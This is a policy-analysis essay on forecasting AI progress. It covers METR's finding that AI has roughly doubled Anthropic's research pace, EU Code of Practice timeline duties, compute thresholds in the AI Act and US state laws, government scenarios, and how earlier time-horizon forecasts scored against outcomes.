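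Unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain, and they help explain why the estimates rose so quickly, from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card in September to about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model and then 1.9.

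### How a slow baseline raises the ratio

The figure of 1.9 is the slope of the recent AECI trend divided by the slope of the earlier trend, so a mistake about old models affects it as much as a mistake about new ones.

Suppose a company's leading models score 100, 108, 116 and 124 at six-month intervals, and its next three, also six months apart, score 139, 154 and 169. A line fitted to the first four scores rises by 16 points a year and a line fitted to the last three rises by 30, so the ratio is about 1.9. Now suppose the tests had understated the third and fourth models by four points each. Correcting their scores raises the first slope to 19.2 points a year and lowers the ratio to about 1.6, even though the scores of the last three models haven't changed.

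When METR added other developers' models, the ratio of the recent rate of progress to the earlier rate fell to 1.4. This could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The recent trend on METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times a baseline of 15 points a year and 1.4 times a baseline of 21. Raising the earlier trend by six points a year would therefore reduce a near-doubling to a moderate speed-up.

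The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user had Claude redraw METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a steeper line. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the steeper line began ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview. METR argued against a jump with no change in slope, but a jump with a smaller change in slope fits the data quite well.

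Including a jump in a description of the past year makes sense because it is real progress, but a forecast for the next year should count it only if another jump is likely. In dprkay's view, progress was about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

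The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's doubling may instead come from a change in training methods that OpenAI made earlier. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's doubling to AI agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough to help much.

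This would also explain why including all developers lowers METR's ratio. If OpenAI had already sped up, the industry's earlier trend was steeper than Anthropic's. However, the cause of the 2024 change is unclear. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written reasoning within the same few months.

If a change in training methods caused the speed-up, the slope should rise once and then stay constant, as OpenAI's roughly did. If AI is driving the speed-up, the slope should keep rising as the models get better at research. A year of data after one break is too little to tell which explanation is right, but data from several more models could be enough.

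Hiring is another possible explanation for the doubling. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that requirement would fail only if these alternatives explained nearly all of it.

### What Anthropic redacted

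Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed the reasons for it. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

This reason is plausible, because a detailed account of what made research faster would help a competitor do the same. METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

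The unpublished evidence is mixed. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. One Anthropic researcher preferred an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation. It is therefore unclear whether the unpublished evidence is more alarming than the public evidence. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let at least some outsiders see the full report.

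### Why doubled progress requires much more research labour

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have much more than doubled research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the increase at about tenfold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps.

The first concerns training compute. METR found that its growth had not sped up, so better algorithms must supply all of the extra growth in effective compute. If $c$ is the usual yearly contribution of computing power and $a$ that of algorithms, both on a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

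$$\frac{2(c+a)-c}{a} = 2 + \frac{c}{a}.$$

The figure is 3 if the two normally contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms normally contribute twice as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step accounts for the computing power researchers also need for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important, so research output is proportional to the square root of each. Without extra computing power, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.

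Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose that each year of ordinary progress makes the next advance require 1.5 times as much research effort, and that hiring and new chips normally supply exactly that increase. After six months at triple speed, the company has made 18 months of ordinary progress. The next advance now requires $1.5^{1.5} \approx 1.84$ times the original effort, but ordinary growth has supplied only $1.5^{0.5} \approx 1.22$ times. AI has to make up the remaining factor of 1.5, which takes 2.25 times as much labour. Multiplying this by the original ninefold increase gives about 20-fold. The same calculation at double speed gives about sixfold. Cotra's tenfold estimate falls between these two invented cases.

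Cotra compares ten times the labour to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from giving every researcher a team of ten, because people in teams have to coordinate.

### Testing the tenfold estimate

The answer depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. The table shows how much labour the first two steps require if labour matters more or less than Cotra assumes. The exponent is the share of research output that depends on labour, and Cotra uses 0.5.

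| Exponent on labour | Algorithms twice as fast | Algorithms 2.5 times as fast | Algorithms three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10-fold | 21-fold | 39-fold |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 6-fold | 9-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.7-fold | 3.7-fold | 4.8-fold |

METR's Thomas Kwa has a lower estimate. He thinks overall research output doubles when researchers are about 3.5 times as productive, though he presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. His figure corresponds to an exponent of about 0.55, which is close to Cotra's, so much of the difference between their estimates probably comes from her allowances for training compute and for ideas getting harder to find.

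The result also depends on METR's estimate of the speed-up, which is uncertain. If computing power and algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, the first two steps imply that a 1.3-fold speed-up needs only 2.6 times the labour, while a threefold speed-up needs 25 times. These steps also rely on the assumption that gaining twice as many AECI points a year means twice the growth in effective compute, which may not hold if points at the top of the scale are easier to gain.

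Cotra notes that her estimate matches informal reports from Anthropic staff, who now put their gain from internal models at about twelvefold. Running the first two steps in reverse gives some further support. A twelvefold increase in labour would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 2.2. The fourfold increase that staff reported in April would give 1.5, which fits Anthropic's view at the time that the rate of progress was well short of doubling. Redwood Research's figure of 1.55-fold would give only 1.1.

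But these are still people's impressions of their own productivity, the kind of evidence METR had criticised in May. Staff who know their company is close to a threshold of two may also have that number in mind when they answer. The agreement makes a tenfold gain more believable but does little to narrow the range.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds also matters for Anthropic's threshold, which requires that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: better models must supply more research labour, that labour must produce more total research effort, and that effort must produce better models.

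He thinks the evidence for the first link is now much stronger, because two years of progress on the index seems to have brought a very large increase in labour. He remains doubtful about the second link. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. It does not rule out the view that a shortage of computing power will stop the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, and researchers can't discover those without larger training runs.

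The third link looks slightly stronger because some of the progress in late 2025 came without extra research effort. Davidson concludes that accelerating progress is more likely than he had thought but "far from inevitable". METR saw no obvious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, though it was not confident. Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

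While METR finished its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so Anthropic also had to describe the threshold to investors. In the first week of November, Cotra quoted Anthropic's securities filing as stating that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on November 5. On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that the company had met the threshold.

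The amended filing based this on future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra, by contrast, thought METR's assessment showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

METR's central figures give Anthropic some grounds for its more cautious wording. Set the old pace at 1 and the current pace at 2, and suppose that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would then be 1.2. Anthropic's policy requires double the pace it would expect without AI as well as double the fastest past pace, so the company would need to reach

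$$2 \times 1.2 = 2.4.$$

On these figures, AI has multiplied progress by about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. If AI accounts for all of the increase, a pace of 2 is exactly a doubling. The evidence doesn't show whether AI accounts for all of the increase or only part of it, but a company that expects its next models to help more than its current ones could reasonably expect its pace to pass 2.4.

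A judgment that relies on an expectation is difficult to prove wrong. If progress in 2027 were 1.6 times the old pace, the company could say that it still expected the doubling. Outside measurements may not help, because the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20 covers public models, while the strongest evidence of acceleration comes from models that Anthropic has not released.

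### What the finding set in motion

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. But meeting the threshold required the company only to carry out the projects and outside review in its own plans, not to stop training or withhold a model.

Outside review is the most concrete of these consequences. METR had already reviewed both of the year's Risk Reports, and the finding makes such review part of the plan from now on. Reviewers can't block a decision, so their influence depends on whether Anthropic changes its reports in response, as METR expected it to after the May review.

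The next Risk Report is due by about mid-February 2027. Anthropic could make the November finding testable there by stating what pace it expects, by what date, and what it estimates the pace would be without AI.

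## Using forecasts in law and government planning

Anthropic could announce in November that it expected a doubled rate of progress without giving a date, because its policy does not require one. The European Union's rules are more demanding. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A Code of Practice describes one way to meet those obligations, and companies that sign its safety chapter promise to estimate when their models will reach more dangerous levels.

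The Code is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as the default way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that refuse to sign lose the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The obligations took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not demand information or recall a model until a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has had those powers for only four months.

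### The duty to estimate dates

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the Code's wording. A signatory defines "risk tiers" for each kind of systemic risk, which work much like the capability thresholds in company policies. Measure 1.1 requires the signatory's safety framework to give "estimates of timelines" for when the signatory expects to have a model above the highest tier any of its models has reached.

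These estimates may be time ranges or probability distributions. A signatory may base them on surveys, aggregate forecasts or joint work with other companies, but it has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Under one introductory clause, signatories should also consider the trajectory of AI research when they decide which risks to analyse. Another describes information about future developments as "subject to change". A company has therefore not obviously broken its commitment if an honest forecast turns out to be wrong.

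The AI Act itself requires companies to forecast over a much shorter range. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the Act's computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the Code, the company then has four weeks to confirm its safety framework, and must do so at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. If the company gives notice during training, the regulator should have the estimated dates well before the launch.

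Those dates are more useful in some forms than in others. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time remaining. One of its example tiers is defined by a model that succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours.

Suppose a company's best model has a time horizon of two hours on such challenges, so it is two doublings below the tier. The company is unsure how long a doubling takes, and fills in the template like this:

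| Percentile | Doubling time | Time until the next tier |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 3 months | 6 months |
| 50th | 5 months | 10 months |
| 90th | 8 months | 16 months |

If the safeguards take nine months to build, there is about a 40% chance that a model will reach the tier first. This estimate treats the lower half of the distribution as half of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The company could also have written "6 to 16 months", because the Code accepts time ranges. A regulator could not calculate the 40% from that range without knowing the probability attached to it.

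The regulator also has to combine estimates from different companies, since the public is exposed as soon as one of them reaches a tier without adequate safeguards. Suppose five companies each report a 20% chance of reaching it within a year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

If all five rely on the same trend, which is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them, the probability is only 20%. Joint forecasts would save the companies work, but five similar estimates would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

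So far there is little sign of joint forecasting. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* summarizes the fourth meeting of the signatories' taskforce, on July 17, 2026. It mentions monitoring after release and the clauses that let companies change their safeguards in response to competitors, but no shared timelines.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for giving companies too little guidance on turning its broad requirements into working risk management. The forecasting requirement is a good example, since the Code specifies what form an estimate may take but not what would make it good enough.

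### How companies have answered

The frameworks that OpenAI and Google have published do not give dates for reaching their next tiers.

OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in response to the Code, on May 28. The framework defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. It contains no timeline estimates. However, OpenAI describes it as the public summary of a fuller framework, which may include them. Signatories have to give the unredacted text to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A company could understandably keep such estimates private, because competitors would benefit from knowing when it expects its next big advance.

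OpenAI records "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its case for accepting a model's risks might no longer hold, without forecasting when they might occur.

The structure of the tiers creates two gaps in the duty. First, the duty covers only risks for which a company has defined tiers. OpenAI has none for harmful manipulation (the use of AI to distort people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale) because it considers the research too immature. A company that finds a risk hard to measure therefore does not have to give a date for it, even though it may know least about how fast that risk is growing.

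The other gap is at the top of the scale, where a company whose model has reached the last tier has nothing further to forecast unless it writes a new tier. OpenAI's third cyber tier is worded almost the same as the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI placed a model at that level in September 2026. METR's template addresses this gap by requiring at least one tier beyond what the company's models can already do.

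Google has a milder version of the same problem. Its April 2026 framework has a single critical level for each kind of misuse, so once a model reaches that level, there is no higher level to estimate. Google promises to consider telling governments about a model that has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety, but by then a government would have lost the preparation time a forecast could have given it.

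Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary policy, for California's law and other regulations. The announcement of the framework lists risk tiers, safeguards, protection of model weights and incident response among its contents, but does not mention timelines. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) uses some of the Code's vocabulary, but shared terms do not make the companies' tiers comparable.

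Two broader assessments help explain why dates would be hard to use even if companies published them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the newer frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised "deferred specification", or leaving details until later, because it limits what anyone can assess before a risk materialises. A forecast that a model will give novices "meaningful" help within 12 months is hard to check if the company decides what counts as meaningful after seeing the model.

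The AI Office also needs people who can read the forecasts critically, because without them a regulator could receive a good probabilistic forecast and do nothing with it. When the Code came out in July 2025, the chairs who had led work on its safety chapter warned that the office's staff were always meeting urgent deadlines, so "it is nobody's job" to watch the frontier of AI development. They recommended a technical foresight unit and supported a proposal to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people.

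### Compute thresholds and the trend that overtakes them

Legislators have a different forecasting problem when they decide which models a law covers. They want to cover only the most capable models, but capability is hard to measure, and it can't be measured before a model exists. Most legislators have therefore used training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts.

The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, both set the threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same figure for a reporting requirement, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

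| Law | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ FLOP | The Commission can also designate models below the line | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ operations | The fullest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
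| New York's RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ operations | The same revenue figure, after amendments | The legislature |

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed $10^{26}$ (both 90% intervals). In the same year, Epoch AI projected about ten models above $10^{26}$ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

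Counts rise this fast because smaller developers follow the leaders. If everyone's training compute grows fivefold a year, the rate that Bengio and colleagues reported for the largest models, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power passes any fixed line

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 5} \approx 2.9 \text{ years}$$

after the leader does. Raising the line tenfold, from the EU's figure to California's, buys about 17 months.

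The Code's chairs anticipated this. They wrote their chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that the AI Act's threshold might soon stop identifying only the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. Both figures could be right because one company can release many models, but rules written for a few leading developers would also begin to apply to companies well behind them. The chairs asked the Commission to change its rules because of the projected number of models, which is a clear documented use of a forecast in government.

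The threshold becomes too broad as computing power grows and too narrow as algorithms improve. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of 8 to 216 in the three years since EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. A model as capable as one that needed $10^{25}$ FLOP then might now need between about $5 \times 10^{22}$ and $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

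All of that range is below the EU's $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold for systemic risk. Part of it is even below $10^{23}$ FLOP, the EU's working threshold for treating a model as general-purpose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes both thresholds. Whether legislators should lower or raise the systemic-risk threshold depends on its purpose, which forecasts cannot determine. They should lower it if they chose $10^{25}$ because models of that size could be dangerous in 2023, and raise it if they meant to pick out the most advanced models.

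### Revising the number

The EU can respond most quickly. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Parliament and the Council of member states have three months to object, and can extend that to six. At fivefold annual growth, the compute used in the largest training runs more than doubles in six months, so the Commission would have to allow for some growth when setting the new threshold.

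The Commission can also correct the list of models without changing the threshold. A company whose model passes the threshold can argue that it does not carry systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. *Global AI Governance Overview* quotes the AI Act's underlying definition, which concerns "high impact capabilities" that the Commission can assess with benchmarks and other indicators. The chairs wanted the Commission to make companies' appeals fast and reliable, to consider thresholds based on capability, and to state publicly that it would enforce the rules only for risks specific to the frontier.

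California's law requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The factors it must consider include whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department only advises, so the legislature would have to make any change. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, by which time the largest training runs could be five times bigger. New York's legislature would also have to amend its law.

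The revenue condition makes delay less harmful in both states. A small company that trains a model above $10^{26}$ operations in 2028, when training at that scale is much cheaper, still avoids the most extensive duties. The drawback is that a small company could release a model as dangerous as one that caused a large company to be regulated two years earlier.

A threshold defined relative to the largest training run so far would update automatically. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run. Their median forecast was that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which is stable enough for regulators to plan their staffing around. However, companies often keep their training compute confidential, so a developer might not know where the threshold was. The rule would also release a model from regulation once someone trained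 another with more than ten times the compute, even though the first model would be no safer than before.

The other alternative is a trigger based on capability. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an outside study published by the Commission's research centre, proposes combining a capability trigger with one based on safety benchmark results. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that US law combine capability with a developer's revenue and spending.

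These designs are closer to what legislators care about, but they are subject to the uncertainty of the tests. Compute remains useful as a first filter because it is easy to check and available early. A regulator can tolerate a filter that flags too many models if the only immediate consequence is a test, but the same error would be much more serious if crossing the threshold halted a release.

### Trend reports and scenarios

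Governments also publish forecasts that help officials prepare but carry no legal consequences. The UK AI Security Institute released its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, based on two years of its own tests. The institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete without help was doubling about every eight months. Models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from around 10% in early 2024, and one model was the first to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience.

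The institute measured hacking ability directly, which avoids the common mistake of borrowing a trend from another skill. METR's estimate for software tasks at that time was a doubling every 165 days, or about five and a half months. Going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, which is 24 months at the institute's rate and 16 at METR's. An official who used the software trend to plan defences against hacking would have expected eight-hour tasks eight months too early, if both rates had held. Both estimates were already old by the autumn, when OpenAI classed a model as Critical for cybersecurity.

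The International AI Safety Report 2026, in which Bengio and colleagues projected time horizons of several days on software tasks by 2030, is written for a wider audience of governments. It deliberately avoids recommending specific policies. This makes it easier for governments that disagree to accept the same evidence, but it also lets a minister cite the report in support of either acting now or waiting.

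Scenarios give officials several futures to plan for instead of one trend. The OECD's four scenarios for 2030 range from a stall near 2025 abilities to systems that match or surpass people in most kinds of thinking. The five scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024) combine capability with other uncertainties, such as who controls the systems, how safe they are and how countries cooperate. In one, AI falls short of expectations. In another, a loosely regulated "Wild West", there is a great deal of misuse even though the models are not especially advanced.

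The OECD's scenarios are suited to testing whether a plan would still work if progress sped up. For instance, a security standard that takes three years to write would arrive too late in the scenario where progress accelerates. The British scenarios can reveal dangers that don't depend on faster progress, such as a shortage of fraud investigators.

Neither set comes with probabilities, so officials who want a deadline have to supply their own, and small disagreements can change the answer. Suppose a government thinks that being caught unprepared for six years' progress in two would be ten times as bad as preparing for nothing. It would then start preparing if it put the probability of such progress above about 9%, the same limit as before. In Bengio and colleagues' pilot study, superforecasters gave 8% and AI forecasting experts gave 20%, so the government would wait if it trusted the superforecasters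 and start if it trusted the experts.

### A time-horizon forecast for Washington

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, METR sent it a forecast based on time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) reported that this length had grown more than 100-fold in five years, to over 30 minutes, and that AI would handle month-long tasks within five more years if the trend continued.

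Going from 30 minutes to a work-month of 167 hours takes 8.4 doublings, which is 4.9 years at seven months per doubling. At the faster pace of four months, it takes 2.8 years. METR gave the government only the longer figure, a few days before it published the study with both trends.

METR used the forecast to support four requests to the government. It asked the government to help developers improve their security and to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead work on standards for measuring dangerous capabilities. It also asked officials to prepare interventions that would apply above certain thresholds, with reporting and outside oversight for larger training runs and stronger security for more capable models. The fourth request was to measure how far AI had automated research inside the leading companies.

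The Action Plan the White House released that July includes work with developers to protect their technology and government evaluations of national security risks. Both overlap with METR's requests. But the White House had received more than 10,000 submissions, many companies and researchers had asked for similar things, and the plan does not cite a time-horizon forecast or adopt METR's thresholds for intervention. The overlap is therefore not evidence that the forecast influenced the plan. A government paper would document such influence only if it cited the forecast and identified the deadline, budget or rule that the forecast changed.

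METR had no legal mandate, so its measurement of research automation at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 depended on the company's agreement, and Anthropic could redact the evidence. A government with legal powers to inspect could have seen the unredacted evidence and compared it with evidence from other companies.

### Burnham's speech

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that the world might be close to a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

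The warning is a loose forecast. "Near" could mean next year or the end of the decade, and checking the forecast later would require a definition of improvement without human direction. Anthropic's threshold has many of the same problems, but it at least specifies a doubling.

Burnham spoke less than three weeks after Anthropic announced that it expected progress to be twice as fast as before. The timing makes a connection plausible but does not prove one.

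Burnham announced a new committee and a diplomatic goal, but set no date or capability level for further action. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the tipping point is as close as he fears, that order leaves little time for the bill.

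### Triggers in law, or resilience first

METR's submission represents the view that governments should use trends to decide in advance what they will require when AI reaches a given level. The main argument for this is that legislation is slow. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and the Commission could enforce its rules for general-purpose models from August 2026, 32 months later. In that time, a one-hour time horizon would grow to about 24 hours if it doubled every seven months, as in METR's original trend, or to 256 hours if it doubled every four months. A legislature that starts drafting only after a dangerous model appears would therefore face much more capable models by the time its rules could be enforced.

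A legal trigger also applies to every company at once. Developers have written clauses that let them lower their safeguards if a competitor is less careful. CADE reports that the AI Office wants them to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances. A common legal requirement would remove much of the reason for these clauses.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right.

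If institutions adapt to AI slowly, capability trends are a poor guide to timing much of economic and social policy. A model might pass a threshold years before it affects hospitals or courts. This argument is weaker for threats that don't need institutions to adapt. A criminal group can start using a better hacking model the day it becomes available, and a company automating its own research doesn't have to persuade anyone else to change.

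They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This gap affects which triggers a law could use. A test of hacking ability measures something close to the danger itself, but a trigger for automated research would depend on judgement and confidential company data, and companies could dispute it for months.

Even a good test leaves a legal question about who has to prove what. Suppose a law applies to models with a time horizon above 40 hours, and the test is as uncertain as METR's was for Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55. If a developer has to show that its model is below the line, the law takes effect when the top of the interval reaches 40 hours, at an estimate of about 12 hours. If the regulator has to show that the model is above it, the estimate must reach about 75 hours. The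 difference is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{55}{8.5}\right) \approx 2.7 \text{ doublings,}$$

or nearly ten months at the latest published doubling time of 3.6 months. Legislators could spend a long time debating whether the number should be 30 or 40 hours, a difference of about six weeks, and settle something much more important in the clause on burden of proof.

A law shouldn't name a particular version of a test either. METR changed its tasks in January 2026 and again in November, so a statute that had set a threshold in hours on the original tasks would now rely on a scale that can't measure the leading models. A better statute would describe the dangerous ability and have a technical body choose and update the test.

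Governments can build resilience without knowing exactly when a dangerous model will arrive. Faster repair of software flaws, better disease surveillance and tested emergency plans are useful whether it arrives in 2027 or 2032, and some would be worth paying for even without AI. But a government with a limited budget still needs some idea of what attackers will soon be able to do, so it can decide whether to protect hospitals or power grids first, and how quickly. Resilience also helps less with dangers that begin inside an AI company, where the earliest protection is someone with the right to inspect what the company is doing.

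The two positions therefore differ less on preparation than on automatic, expensive consequences. Governments have good reason to set triggers now for reporting, testing and inspection, because a false alarm costs little and the results improve the evidence. They can also start slow defensive work without waiting for a trigger. Current trends are too uncertain to be the sole trigger for measures such as blocking a release. A legislature could authorize a regulator in advance to take such measures, but require measured evidence about the particular model before the regulator acts.

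## Checking past forecasts against what happened

The track record of earlier forecasts should partly determine how much a law or safety policy relies on a trend. A forecast that someone acted on can be scored by how far it was from the outcome and by whether a person who followed it would have been ready in time.

For time horizons, it is easiest to express the error in doublings:

$$\text{error} = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{measured horizon}}{\text{predicted horizon}}\right)$$

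A positive error means AI progressed faster than forecast. Multiplying the error by the forecast doubling time gives how many months early the model came.

The Brier score is a common measure of how accurate probability forecasts are. It equals $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

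### METR's seven-month trend

When METR researchers published the seven-month doubling time in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. The table projects that horizon forward from the end of February 2025, doubling it every seven months and, for comparison, every four months, a faster pace the researchers mentioned as a possibility.

| Date | Model | Predicted at seven months | Predicted at four months | Measured |
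|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 1 h 45 min | 2 h 35 min | 2 h 17 min |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 h 25 min | 4 h 45 min | Almost 5 h |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 h 50 min | 10 h 20 min | About 16 h |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 8 h | 38 h | About a working week |

The seven-month forecast was 0.4 doublings too low for GPT-5, 1.0 for Opus 4.5 and 2.1 for Mythos Preview. METR changed its tasks in January 2026 and again in November, which accounts for some of the later error. If the two scales agree at one hour, Costa's conversion (about 1.2 new doublings for each old one) turns Mythos Preview's 16 hours on the new scale into about 10 on the old one. The forecast error then falls to 1.4 doublings, and the model is almost exactly on the four-month trend.

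METR's researchers had therefore identified the right trend in March 2025, but they had few models to support it and gave it less weight.

Suppose a developer decided at that time that a 16-hour model would require a safeguard that takes nine months to build. Using the seven-month trend, the developer would expect four doublings to take 28 months, and would plan to start work in September 2026 and finish in June 2027. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so the safeguard would have been more than 14 months late. If the developer had used the four-month trend, the safeguard would have been less than three months late.

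Updating only the starting point would not have solved the problem. After Opus 4.5, a developer that still assumed seven months per doubling would have expected a 16-hour model in another 12 months. It would have started work about three months later and finished about eight months too late.

The commentary *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but none has appeared so far. Early in 2026 it put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, and in November the published figure was still about 3.6 months.

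### The projection to spring 2026

In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR assessed whether OpenAI's next six months of development would be safe. It projected a worst-case time horizon (the 97.5th percentile) of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 and used 20 hours as its upper limit.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Mythos Preview reached about 16 in April. Mythos Preview was below the 20-hour limit but above the 97.5th percentile, which outcomes should exceed only one time in 40. However, METR measured both models on the new tasks, and Costa's conversion would lower their results to about 8 and 10 hours, both below the projection. Both models are also Anthropic's, while the projection covered only OpenAI. The industry's leading models came close to METR's worst case, but this comparison doesn't show that the projection failed.

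METR's conclusion about danger has held up better. It thought OpenAI's models were unlikely to speed up researchers tenfold in that period. Even the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported in April was well short of that.

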